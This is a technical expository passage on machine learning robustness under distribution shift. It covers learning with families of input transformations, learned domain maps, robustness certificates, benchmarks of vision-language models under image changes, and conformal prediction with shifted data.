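No predictor does well under $T_3$, perhaps because it masks the part of the image needed for prediction. The lowest achievable worst-case error is therefore 49%, and all three predictors attain it. A learner that minimises worst-case error may return $h_3$, which is little better than chance under every map, even though $h_1$ is right 99% of the time under two of them. Minimising worst-case regret would select $h_1$, but the learner would first have to train a separate predictor for each map.

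### Succeeding on as many maps as possible

Montasser and colleagues' remedy is to fix an acceptable error $\varepsilon$ and count the maps on which a predictor meets it. With $T(S)$ again denoting the training set after applying $T$ to every input, the learner returns

$$\hat h\in\arg\max_{h\in H}\ \#\{T\in\mathcal T:\ \mathrm{err}(h,T(S))\le\varepsilon\}.$$

If the training errors match the table and $\varepsilon$ is 3%, then $h_1$ scores 2, $h_2$ scores 1 and $h_3$ scores 0. The hopeless map no longer affects the choice, because it adds nothing to any score.

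The guarantee compares two counts of true errors. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\#\{T:\mathrm{err}(\hat h,T(D))\le3\varepsilon\}\ \ge\ \max_{h\in H}\ \#\{T:\mathrm{err}(h,T(D))\le\varepsilon/3\}.$$

For example, suppose some predictor in $H$ has a true error of at most 1% on 700 of the 775 maps in the running example. With $\varepsilon=3\%$, the learner's predictor has an error of at most 9% on at least 700 maps, though they may not be the same 700.

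The constants come from the gap between training error and true error. With enough examples, if one of the two is $e$, the other is at most

$$e+\sqrt{e\,\varepsilon/3}+\varepsilon/3,$$

for every predictor and map at once. A true error of $\varepsilon/3$ therefore allows a training error of at most $\varepsilon/3+\varepsilon/3+\varepsilon/3=\varepsilon$, so the rule counts every map on which the best predictor reaches $\varepsilon/3$. In the other direction, a training error of $\varepsilon$ allows a true error of at most about $1.91\varepsilon$. The theorem rounds this up to $3\varepsilon$, so the 9% in the example could be 5.8%.

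On the order of $(v\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples suffice, where $v$ is the VC dimension of the composed class. The worst-case bound has $\varepsilon^2$ in the denominator instead. The improvement is possible because small error rates can be measured with smaller absolute error. With 10,000 examples, a predictor's measured error is typically off by 0.1 percentage points if its true error is 1%, and by 0.5 points if its true error is 50%.

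The same inequality bounds the error on each map separately, including maps on which the predictor fails. If the training error under some tilt is 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 3%, the true error under that tilt is at most 14.2%. The warehouse's operators therefore know which camera positions they have to prevent by other means, such as a stronger bracket.

The rule can choose badly if one of those positions does occur. Suppose one predictor has errors of 1%, 1% and 100% on three maps, and another has 4% on all three. With $\varepsilon=3\%$, the rule picks the first. It also does not distinguish a predictor with 4% error on every map from one with 40%, since both miss the threshold everywhere. A small improvement usually leaves the count unchanged, which makes the rule awkward to use with gradient descent. Montasser and colleagues give methods for worst-case error and for regret that only call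 ERM, but they state this rule only as a direct search through $H$.

Counting also makes the result depend on how the list of transformations is written. For the typeface in which a "6" is exactly an upside-down "9", a family might contain 31 nearly upright rotations and 32 nearly upside-down ones. The upside-down rotations do not preserve labels, but a predictor that reads every "6" shape as a nine and every "9" shape as a six is right under all 32 of them. The rule therefore selects it over a predictor that reads upright digits correctly, which is right under only 31.

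Weights can prevent this. The learner gives each map $T$ a weight $w(T)$ between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1, and chooses a predictor that maximises the total weight of the maps on which its training error is at most $\varepsilon$. The guarantee carries over with weights in place of counts. The maps on which the learner's predictor has error at most $3\varepsilon$ have at least as much total weight as those on which the best predictor has error at most $\varepsilon/3$. (Montasser and colleagues' remark on weights swaps these two constants, which their proof does not support.) If the upside-down rotations share a weight of 0.01 and the upright ones share 0.99, the learner chooses the sensible predictor.

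Weights also help when the list of transformations is infinite. If the transformations add 1, 2, 3 and so on to a number, a predictor that succeeds on every even shift and one that succeeds on all shifts both have infinitely many successes, so counting doesn't distinguish them. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first scores 1/3 and the second scores 1.

### Why not include every map?

If including a map that fails does no harm, the list could contain every conceivable map. Brenier's theorem of 1991, from the first section, seems to support this, since it supplies a map from the source inputs to the target inputs under mild conditions: the source distribution has a density and both distributions have finite variance. When the inputs are single numbers, the map sends each quantile of the source to the same quantile of the target, so the median goes to the median. The density condition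 rules out a source concentrated on one input, which no map could spread over two.

But such a map need not match the labels. Suppose each parcel has a roughness score, spread evenly between 0 and 1 for intact parcels and between 1 and 2 for damaged ones. Half of the source parcels and a quarter of the target parcels are damaged. The quantile map multiplies every score up to 1.5 by 2/3, which moves damaged parcels with scores between 1 and 1.5 into the intact range. $T(D)$ then has the same input distribution as the target but the wrong label on a quarter of its parcels. A predictor that is perfect on the target has an error of 25% on $T(D)$, so training on $T(D)$ would penalise it.

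Rich families also raise the number of examples needed. As shown earlier, a family of all maps can make the VC dimension of the composed class infinite, and guarantees based on that dimension then no longer apply. Restricting the maps to those computed by a neural network keeps the bound on the dimension finite. For a ReLU predictor with 10 layers and a million weights, adding a map network of the same size multiplies the bound by about 4.2, according to the formula given earlier.

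The best achievable error worsens even more. Suppose 10% of parcels are damaged and the family contains all maps. For any predictor that can output both "damaged" and "intact", some map sends every intact parcel to a picture classified as "damaged" and every damaged parcel to a picture classified as "intact", so the predictor's worst-case error is 100%. Always answering "intact" has an error of 10% under every map, so a learner that minimises worst-case error would return this useless predictor even with unlimited data.

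### Learning the maps from data

A more promising way to get a family of transformations is to compare data from several places. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, consider a classifier trained on images from some hospitals and used in others. They assume that a function $G(x,e)$ turns an underlying image $x$ into the image that hospital $e$ would record, and that the label depends on $x$ in the same way at every hospital. Each hospital $e$ then corresponds to one label-preserving map, $G(\cdot,e)$, and the worst error over hospitals equals the worst error over these maps.

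Nobody has a formula for how stains and lighting differ between hospitals, so Robey and colleagues train a network to approximate $G$. One part of the network separates an image into content and a style code, and another combines the content with a randomly drawn style code to produce a new image. They then train the classifier with a penalty on the difference between its predictions for two styles of the same image. The training algorithm raises the penalty's weight while the average difference exceeds a fixed margin and lowers it when the difference is smaller.

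In *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022) assume that the label depends on an input only through a causal feature $g(x)$ and independent noise. In a photograph of a cow, $g(x)$ might be the animal's outline, while the meadow behind it is irrelevant. A map $T$ is suitable if it preserves the causal feature, so that $g(T(x))=g(x)$ for every input $x$. It is often easier to name such maps than to write down $g$. For example, replacing the meadow with a beach clearly doesn't change the label "cow", but it is hard to say which function of the pixels gives the outline.

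Wang and colleagues prove that if the learner knows all such maps, it can minimise the worst-case loss over them with a best predictor based on $g(x)$, using data from one source. A smaller set of maps can be enough, provided that applying them in sequence can turn any input into any other with the same causal feature. For example, a one-degree rotation can replace all 360 whole-degree rotations. The learner then minimises the ordinary loss over predictors whose outputs do not change under any map in the set.

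Exact invariance to a transformation can be dangerous because it also holds when the transformation is repeated. If a predictor never changes its answer when an image is rotated by one degree, it won't change its answer after 180 such rotations either, so it can't distinguish a six from a nine that has the same shape upside down. Wang and colleagues mention rotations and flips of handwritten digits as transformations that don't change the causal feature, but this isn't true for every digit.

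For photographs, they learn maps between the styles in the training data with CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style into another. They then penalise the largest change that any of these maps causes in the classifier's prediction. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, from both studies. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. Tests on these two datasets use a style or collection that was absent from training. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and FMoW contains aerial views.

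| Study | Dataset | Ordinary training | Learned maps and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | Camelyon17 | 73.3 | 94.8 |
| Robey and colleagues | FMoW | 51.3 | 52.3 |
| Robey and colleagues | PACS | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | PACS | 85.5 | 88.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | VLCS | 77.5 | 79.3 |

The only large gain is on Camelyon17, where hospitals differ mainly in colour and brightness, which the learned network can easily vary. The penalty matters as much as the maps. When Wang and colleagues added the CycleGAN pictures to the training data without the penalty, accuracy on PACS averaged 85.7%, almost the same as without the pictures.

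Robey and colleagues also tested a dataset that violates their second assumption. In ColoredMNIST, a digit's colour is correlated with its label in training, and the hardest test reverses this correlation. Ordinary training reached 10.0% accuracy on that test, and training with the learned maps and the penalty reached 63.5%. The learned maps recoloured digits, so the classifier had to give a red five and a green five the same answer. A predictor whose output does not change under the map is safe even when the map depends on the label, but a low worst-case error alone does not ensure this safety. In a similar test, Wang and colleagues reached 96.9%, while six other methods reached at most 28.1%, but their method used the uncoloured original of every training digit and so already had the map it needed.

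Neither method can confirm that its maps are correct. The translation networks learn what images look like and do not check labels, so they could in principle add or remove the sign of a tumour. The training data may also lack the change that matters later. If one hospital in ten uses an unusual scanner, there is a 59% chance that five randomly chosen hospitals include none of these, and it takes 29 hospitals to bring that chance below 5%. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang note in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* that in practice the training distributions rarely vary enough to determine the worst-case error.

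*Why Domain Generalization Fail* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that a predictor works in every domain if it is optimal on the training domains and on every transformed version of them produced by a map that preserves the causal feature. The proof also assumes that the training domains together cover all the causal features that can occur. But a learner with a few domains cannot verify that it has all these maps. The paper also cites several comparisons in which methods for unseen domains, including learned augmentation, do not consistently beat ordinary training. The gains of two or three points in the table are therefore weaker evidence than the result on Camelyon17.

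A learner that does not know the transformations can sometimes use pairs of examples that should receive the same answer, such as photographs of one parcel from two cameras. *GRIT* (2025) uses a limited number of noisy pairs to estimate which directions in the data a linear predictor should ignore. Its bound on the harm from changes in those directions separates the size of the change from the predictor's sensitivity to it. Using the pairs reduces that sensitivity, so they can help even if they do not resemble the target data.

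### When the list is slightly wrong

Even a carefully chosen family of transformations will miss some details. Suppose the family includes the camera's tilt but not the glare that sunlight produces in 3% of the photographs. The target distribution $Q$ is then close to $T(D)$, where $T$ is the map for that tilt, but no map in the family produces $Q$ exactly.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. One such event is that $h$ mislabels the example. If $Q$ is within total variation $\alpha$ of $T(D)$, the two error rates therefore differ by at most $\alpha$, and

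$$\mathrm{err}(h,Q)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}(h,T(D))+\alpha\ \le\ W(h)+\alpha,$$

where $W(h)$ is the worst-case error. For the glare, $\alpha$ is at most 0.03. A learner that guarantees an error of $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty+\varepsilon$ on the listed maps thus guarantees $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty+\varepsilon+0.03$ on the sunny warehouse. The distance covers labels as well as inputs, so a list that spoils 3% of the labels adds at most the same amount.

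This bound is useless if the camera tilts by 7 degrees and the list contains only 6 and 8. Photographs tilted by 6 and 7 degrees look alike but almost never agree in every pixel, so $\alpha$ is close to 1. A different comparison works better. Let $T'$ be the true map and $T$ a listed one, and let $\beta$ be the probability that $h(T'(x))\ne h(T(x))$. Whenever $h$ is wrong about $T'(x)$, either it is also wrong about $T(x)$ or its answers on the two pictures differ. Hence

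$$\mathrm{err}(h,T'(D))\ \le\ \mathrm{err}(h,T(D))+\beta.$$

The learner can estimate $\beta$ by applying both maps to fresh unlabelled source photographs and counting how often the predictor's answer differs between them. For example, in the experiment in the first section, the image model DINOv2 kept its label under every one-pixel move for about 93% of the test images. On images like those, omitting any one of these moves from the list would add at most about seven percentage points. Unlike $\alpha$, $\beta$ depends on the predictor, so the learner has to measure it after training.

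Darzi and Marx (2025), in *Structured Robustness for Distribution Shifts*, build some of this slack into training. Their method, STAR, lets the opponent choose a map and then reweight the transformed data:

$$\min_{h\in H}\ \max_{T\in\mathcal T}\ \max_{Q:\ D_f(Q,\,T(S))\le\rho}\ \mathrm{err}(h,Q).$$

Here $D_f$ is an $f$-divergence, such as the KL divergence, and $\rho$ is the radius of the ball around each transformed training set. If the only map is the identity, the rule becomes ordinary distributionally robust optimisation. If $\rho$ is zero, it becomes the earlier rule that minimises the largest training error.

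With a KL divergence ball of radius 0.01, the opponent can raise the share of damaged parcels from 10% to 14% while also tilting the camera. No list of maps covers such a change in proportions. The opponent can also raise the error under some map from 5% to 8.4% by giving more weight to the misclassified pictures. But reweighting pictures tilted by 6 degrees never produces one tilted by 7, so the ball does not make up for a map missing from the list.

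Darzi and Marx prove that minimising this quantity on the training data gives a low worst-case error over all the allowed shifts, with high probability. They quantify how many extra examples are needed because of the opponent's added freedom, and give guidance on choosing the radius. They also report better results than the baselines on synthetic data and image benchmarks.

### Using a few examples from the target

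Some data from the target make this guesswork easier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in the work on projections from the first section, ask how few target examples are enough. The learner has a class $\Phi$ of *feature maps*, which turn an input into a simpler description, such as a few of its coordinates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues assume that some map in $\Phi$, unknown to the learner, keeps all the information needed to classify the source, places every target input near a source input, and places inputs near each other only if they have the same label.

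Source data alone can rule out feature maps that lose information about the source labels. Unlabelled target data can also rule out maps that leave target inputs far from all source inputs. But a learner cannot tell from either whether nearby source and target inputs have the same label. For example, suppose that in some typeface a six is a nine turned upside down, and that the two digits are equally common. Turning the camera upside down then produces the same mixture of pictures as before, so a learner cannot detect the turn from any number of unlabelled pictures, though one labelled picture is enough.

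When labels are necessary, the method uses them only to choose a feature map. For each map in $\Phi$, it builds a classifier that labels an input according to its nearest neighbours in the source data, and it keeps the map whose classifier makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled target examples. With enough source examples, the number of target examples that suffices to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible error has the order of

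$$\frac{\partial(\Phi)\,\log(n+\partial(\Phi))+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of source examples and $\partial(\Phi)$ is the *distance dimension*. This is the VC dimension of all comparisons of the form "are $a$ and $b$ at least as far apart as $c$ and $d$ after applying the feature map?" Nearest-neighbour methods depend only on such comparisons.

For feature maps that keep $K$ of $p$ coordinates, the distance dimension is at most $K\log p$. If two of ten coordinates matter and the learner has a million source examples, the formula gives about 9,500 target examples for $\varepsilon=0.1$, before constants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a rate for comparison under which nearest neighbours or similar methods trained on the target alone can need on the order of $10^{11}$. For arbitrary linear projections, their bound on the distance dimension is $p^2$, so the reduction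 in target examples is smaller. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) also relies on a small number of relevant coordinates. It proves that a learner can generalise from source data even when the two distributions differ completely on all the other coordinates, but leaves the problem of finding explicit algorithms open.

The warehouse can divide the work in the same way. It trains one specialist for each of the 775 maps on transformed source photographs, waits until the bracket has sagged, and then labels some photographs from the tilted camera. If one specialist makes no errors at the new position, 189 labelled photographs are enough to find a specialist with an error of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. The warehouse no longer needs a single predictor for all positions, but it has to notice the tilt and label new photographs.

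Detecting the shift can also be a goal in itself. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Patel, Klivans and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that may refuse to answer. Some reject an entire test set when they detect a shift, and others reject only individual inputs that look unfamiliar. The paper shows that the two abilities are equivalent when the learner assumes nothing about the distributions. A learner that can refuse needs no list of transformations, but it may reject photographs from a slightly tilted camera that a predictor trained on rotations would classify correctly.

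## Testing a trained model on the whole family

Testing a finished predictor takes far fewer examples than training one, because the test only has to estimate the errors of that predictor, not of every member of $H$. The warehouse takes labelled photographs that it did not use for training, applies every map in the family to each of them, and computes the predictor's error rate under each map. The largest of these rates estimates the worst-case error $W$. This works for any predictor, including a neural network whose training came with no guarantee.

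### The margin for many maps at once

In the running example, testing the model on all 10,000 MNIST test digits under each of the 775 maps takes 7.75 million predictions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error under any one map is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence.

That margin suits a map that the tester picks before seeing any results. But the tester finds the worst map by comparing all 775, and with a 5% risk for each, as many as 39 of the error rates may be off by more than the margin, on average. The remedy is to divide the 5% among the $k=775$ maps. With $n=10{,}000$ digits, the margin becomes

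$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 31{,}000}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.023.$$

With probability at least 95%, all 775 measured error rates are then within 2.3 percentage points of the true rates, so the largest measured rate is also within 2.3 points of the largest true rate. If the largest measured error is 5%, $W$ is at most 7.3%. The calculation only adds up probabilities of failure, so it doesn't matter that every map uses the same digits.

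Comparing more networks increases the required margin only slightly. A tester who tries 20 networks and keeps the best one needs a margin of 2.6 points to cover all 15,500 pairs of network and map. Reducing the margin takes many more digits, about 52,000 for a margin of one point across all 775 maps. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose when errors are rare. If a network makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 digits under one map, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true error at 4.3%, while the Chernoff bound gives 2.7%. Both bounds hold for all maps at once.

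The largest measured error tends to overestimate the largest true error, because a map's measured error can be high partly by chance. If every map had a true error of 5% and the 775 measurements were independent, the largest measured error would be about 5.7%. Reusing the same digits for every map correlates the measurements, which reduces this bias.

The same predictions give the per-input error $P$, which Engstrom and colleagues measured in their early study. $P$ is a single number, so its margin is 1.4 points.

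### Between the grid points

These margins don't cover the maps between the grid's points, such as a shift of exactly one pixel. A finer grid, with steps of one degree and half a pixel, would contain 10,309 maps. The margin would grow only from 2.3 to 2.5 points, but the test would take 13 times as many predictions. Yang and colleagues measured only slightly lower accuracy for their networks on a finer grid, which is some reassurance, but a network could still fail on a narrow range of maps between two points of any grid.

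A *certificate* proves that a predictor's answer for a single picture stays the same over a continuous range of angles or shifts.

One way to get a certificate is to bound the network's output over the whole range of transformations. Suppose a picture has a single lit pixel, and the shift $s$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5 pixels. Interpolation gives the original pixel a brightness of $1-s$ and its neighbour a brightness of $s$. A classifier answers "+" if the total brightness exceeds 0.8. The total is always 1, so the answer never changes. But a program that tracks only the range of each pixel puts one between 0.5 and 1 and the other between 0 and 0.5. Adding these ranges gives a total between 0.5 and 1.5, which includes values below 0.8, so the proof fails. If the program splits the shifts into five ranges of 0.1 pixels each, the total lies between 0.9 and 1.1 in every range, and the proof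 succeeds.

For a real network, the program computes such ranges through every layer and checks that the correct label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label. The resulting guarantee is certain and applies to the network itself. The method takes a lot of computation because the ranges widen from layer to layer, so the pieces have to be small. Dividing the angle and the two shifts into 100 pieces each gives a million combinations to check per picture. Methods that also track how the pixels change together need fewer pieces but more work on each. Deep networks usually need special training to keep the ranges narrow enough.

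*Randomised smoothing* avoids looking inside the network, but it changes the predictor. The program turns the picture by many random angles, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the network's most common answer. Suppose a random copy gets that answer with probability $p>1/2$. Tilting the picture by $\varphi$ beforehand just moves the bell curve of angles by $\varphi$. The probability of the answer is then still at least

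$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{|\varphi|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. This stays above 1/2 as long as $|\varphi|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the smoothed predictor gives the same answer for all those tilts.

With $\sigma=15$ degrees, a certificate for every tilt below 30 degrees requires $p\ge97.7\%$. The program has to estimate $p$ from samples. If 301 random copies all get the same answer, the program can issue the certificate with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is high enough. If some copies disagree, the program needs more samples.

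This argument relies on two rotations in a row being equal to one rotation by the sum of the angles, which is not quite true on a pixel grid. Fischer and colleagues therefore add a second round of smoothing, with pixel noise, to account for the resampling error. For rotations, Li and colleagues' TSS instead checks a fine grid of angles and uses smoothing with pixel noise to cover the gaps between them. In 2020, this method certified 30.4% of the tested ImageNet photographs against every rotation of up to 30 degrees.

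If a predictor is both correct and certified on a share $c$ of test pictures, then $P$ is at most $1-c$ over the whole continuous range, apart from sampling error. $W$ is never larger than $P$, so a certified share of 30.4% limits both errors only to about 70%. The real errors may be far lower, because a predictor can be right at every angle on pictures that have no certificate.

### Changed answers in current models

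Most recent measurements concern *vision-language models*, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. These measurements cover lists of maps and don't provide certificates. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open-weight model, multiple-choice questions about photographs before and after small changes. It answered 61.7% of the questions correctly on the original pictures.

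| Change | Versions per picture | Answers that changed (%) | Pictures with any changed answer (%) | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 8 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 61.4 |
| Padding or cropping | 8 | 6.5 | 16.9 | 61.4 |
| Rotation | 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | 59.8 |

Shifts changed one answer in sixteen, and for about one picture in six, at least one of the eight shifts changed the answer. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, because almost as many wrong answers became right (618) as right answers became wrong (694). The average error alone would therefore make the shifts seem harmless.

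Wani and colleagues also measured how far each change moved the model's internal representation of its answer, as a percentage of the typical distance between unrelated pictures. Shifts moved it by 4% and rotations by 9%, so the hidden instability in the paper's title is modest for these maps. Printing text such as "Answer is X" on the picture moved it by 78%, though part of that figure reflects changes in the wording of the model's answer. The printed text always named an option the model had not chosen, so it depended on the model's answer to each picture, and no single map in a family could reproduce it.

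Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. Over all the changes, including the printed text, the share of pictures with at least one changed answer rose from 38% to 48% between the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, and from 47% to 67% between the smaller and larger versions of Google's Gemma 3. The smallest of the eight models was the most stable, with changed answers on 20% of pictures, but it answered only 33% of the questions correctly. Stability alone is a poor measure of quality, since a model that always picks the first option never changes its answer.

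*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) came closer to the test procedure described above. It applied 133 settings, from noise and blur to rotation and masks, and reported each model's largest drop in accuracy. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, the largest drops for nine open-weight models were between 26 and 34 points. The accuracy of the best of these models, Qwen3-VL-30B, fell from 90.7% to 61.3%. The most damaging settings were a resampling operation and an elastic distortion, which warps the picture locally.

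These drops are far too large to be due to chance. With 869 test questions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 7 points on each accuracy, which holds for all 133 settings at once. Many of the differences between settings are smaller than this margin.

How strong a change looks to a person was a poor guide to how much it lowered the model's score. Darkening the pictures heavily lowered the score by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest setting of "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. Flipping the pictures upside down lowered it by 10.3 points, and flipping them left to right by 6.9. Some of the loss from flips may come from a flaw in the test, because the questions and correct answers stayed the same, and a left-right flip changes the right answer to "Which object is on the left?"

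A test can also make a model look robust if its questions hardly depend on the pictures. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level problems, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the pictures and 24.4% without them. Altering the pictures raised its score slightly, on average, over all 133 settings.

### Naming the rotation is a different ability

A predictor can give the same answer at every angle without being able to identify the angle. If its internal features were exactly the same at every angle, they would contain no information about the rotation. Tests of whether a model can identify a rotation therefore don't measure its worst-case error.

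Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, showed models photographs turned anticlockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked which it was. These are the percentages of correct answers on a set of 50 photographs:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |

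Models in 2025 recognised upright pictures and usually upside-down ones, but often confused the two sideways positions. Fine-tuning a smaller model didn't fix this. When its accuracy at 90 degrees rose, its accuracy at 270 degrees fell, and vice versa. Niu and colleagues had more success when they turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked GPT-4o how far each version was rotated, subtracted the added turn from each answer and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy at 270 degrees from 21% to 86%.

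The wording of the question also affects accuracy. Qiu and colleagues found that models did better when asked whether two pictures showed the same object than when asked whether one was a rotated version of the other. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to the rotation question almost every time. It was right about every pair of different photographs but recognised only 0.5% of the rotated pairs, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

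The models seem to contain information about the angle. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, fitted linear regressions to the output of the image-processing part of four open-weight models and recovered the angle with an average error below 3 degrees. However, they trained each regression on 80% of the angles of a single picture and tested it on the rest, so nearly every test angle had a training example one degree away. The result shows that the features change smoothly and measurably as a picture turns, but not that one regression could predict the angle of a new picture.

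A third ability is predicting what a rotation would reveal. For example, "16" turned upside down reads "91". Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested nine small open-weight models on 342 strings of this kind. Most could read both the original and the rotated picture over 90% of the time. But when shown only the original and asked what it would read upside down, the best model was right 6% of the time. Models also did much worse at prediction than at reading when given the string as plain text, so poor vision isn't the whole explanation.

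When the bracket sags, the warehouse needs only the first of these abilities, which is to classify photographs correctly at every tilt. Identifying the tilt would help if the warehouse wanted to straighten each photograph before classifying it.

### Noise, masks and the corruption benchmarks

Vision-language models are now fairly robust to noise and masks. In Saxena and colleagues' test, a vertical flip lowered scores by 10.3 points on average. Only three of the 42 types of graded change lowered them more at their highest strength, and none of the three was a noise or a mask. Individual models varied, however. Strong shot noise, for instance, lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1. In Wani and colleagues' experiments, covering part of the picture with an empty box changed 4.3% of answers. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), a multimodal model correctly answered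 59.3%, 60.9% and 58.3% of questions about photographs at three increasing strengths of Gaussian noise.

The standard test for image classifiers is still ImageNet-C, which covers noise, blur, weather and digital distortions. Its companion, ImageNet-P, includes rotations and shifts. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes ImageNet-P as sequences of small changes. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its image model, also called DINOv3, was the most robust on ImageNet-C of the models compared.

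The highest strength may not be a fair test. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out because the corruption often hides the object, so the transformation no longer preserves the label in any useful sense. The paper found that Gaussian noise visibly lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, from the third strength on.

Researchers have also built harder successors, including ImageNet-C̄, with ten other corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC, with twelve. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small image transformers on both, with every corruption at its highest strength. With the better variant of the paper's method, the two networks averaged 51% and 49% accuracy on ImageNet-C̄ and 43% and 42% on ImageNet-3DCC. The networks discarded or merged part of each picture's data to save computation, which may have lowered these figures. On ImageNet-3DCC, they classified only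 16% and 17% of pictures correctly when the corruption was bit errors in the image file. Their worst-case error over the twelve corruptions was therefore at least 83%, against an average of about 57%.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

When a single answer is too unreliable, a classifier can return a set of candidate labels instead. *Conformal prediction* chooses the set so that it contains the correct label with a stated probability, such as 90%. It needs labelled calibration pictures that the network did not train on. Each picture gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

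With nine calibration pictures, the threshold for 90% coverage is the highest of the nine scores. If a tenth picture comes from the same distribution, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new picture's score is above the threshold with probability at most 1/10. The set for the new picture consists of all labels whose score is at most the threshold, so it contains the correct label with probability at least 90%. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but a poor network produces large sets.

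Transforming only one of the ten pictures breaks the symmetry among them. If the tenth is noisy and the others are clean, the network probably gives the tenth picture's correct label a lower probability, so that picture's score is more likely to be the highest. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on coverage using ImageNet-C in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They calibrated a ResNet-152 classifier for 90% coverage on 1,000 clean photographs and tested it on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. Under Gaussian noise, coverage was 87% at the lowest strength and 50% at the highest.

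The repair assumes that all but a share $\rho$ of the scores move by at most $\eta$, while the rest may move anywhere. To keep 90% coverage, the threshold must cover $90\%+\rho$ of clean scores, so that 90% remain covered even if a share $\rho$ moves above it. A further 3.4 percentage points allow for an unlucky calibration set of 1,000. The threshold is then raised by $\eta$ to allow for the smaller movements. With $\rho=2\%$ and $\eta=0.002$, it is the 955th smallest calibration score plus 0.002, whereas the ordinary method uses the 901st.

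If the assumption holds, at least 90% of calibration sets give a threshold with at least 90% coverage. This is stronger than the ordinary guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets. Even on clean photographs, only 55% of calibration sets reached 90% coverage with the ordinary method. Under the mildest motion blur, the repair raised average coverage from 87% to 96%, and all 200 calibration sets reached 90%. The median prediction set grew from 1.8 to 6.8 labels, out of 1,000 possible labels.

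The repair kept its guarantee at the two lowest strengths of noise, motion blur and fog, but weakened beyond them. Raising $\rho$ and $\eta$ helps only up to a point. With 1,000 calibration pictures and a 90% target, $\rho$ can't exceed about 6.5%, because a larger value would put the threshold above every calibration score. Under the strongest noise, the ordinary method lost 40 points of coverage, so $\eta$ would have to make up most of the loss. But scores never exceed 1, so once the threshold reaches 1, every set contains all 1,000 labels. Long and colleagues chose values of $\rho$ and $\eta$ that gave a related method 90% coverage at the lowest strength, which required labelled corrupted pictures.

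If the warehouse knows the family, it can apply each map to the calibration pictures, compute a threshold for each, and use the largest, without having to guess $\rho$ and $\eta$. This threshold is at least as high as the one calibrated for any map in the family, and raising a threshold can only add labels to a set. Coverage is therefore at least 90% under every map, on average over calibration sets. The sets are larger than necessary under the easier maps, and the guarantee doesn't extend to maps outside the family.

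Siahkali and colleagues handle an unknown shift by using unlabelled images from the target distribution. The simplest version treats the network's answers as the correct labels. This makes the scores too low, and the prediction sets contain at most one label, so coverage can't exceed the network's accuracy. Their improved version replaces the answer with a random label whenever the network's probabilities are spread over many labels, which raises the scores and hence the threshold. They use labelled source data to determine how often this happens.

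The target coverage was 80%. On CIFAR-10 with moderately strong noise, calibration on clean pictures gave 52% coverage. The improved method gave 91%, and its sets contained 3.8 of the ten labels on average. Calibration with the true target labels would have needed only 2.3. On handwritten digits with the strongest noise, the improved method raised coverage from 24% to 53%, still far below the target. The theorem behind the method guarantees only the target coverage minus a term that grows with the network's loss on the shifted pictures.
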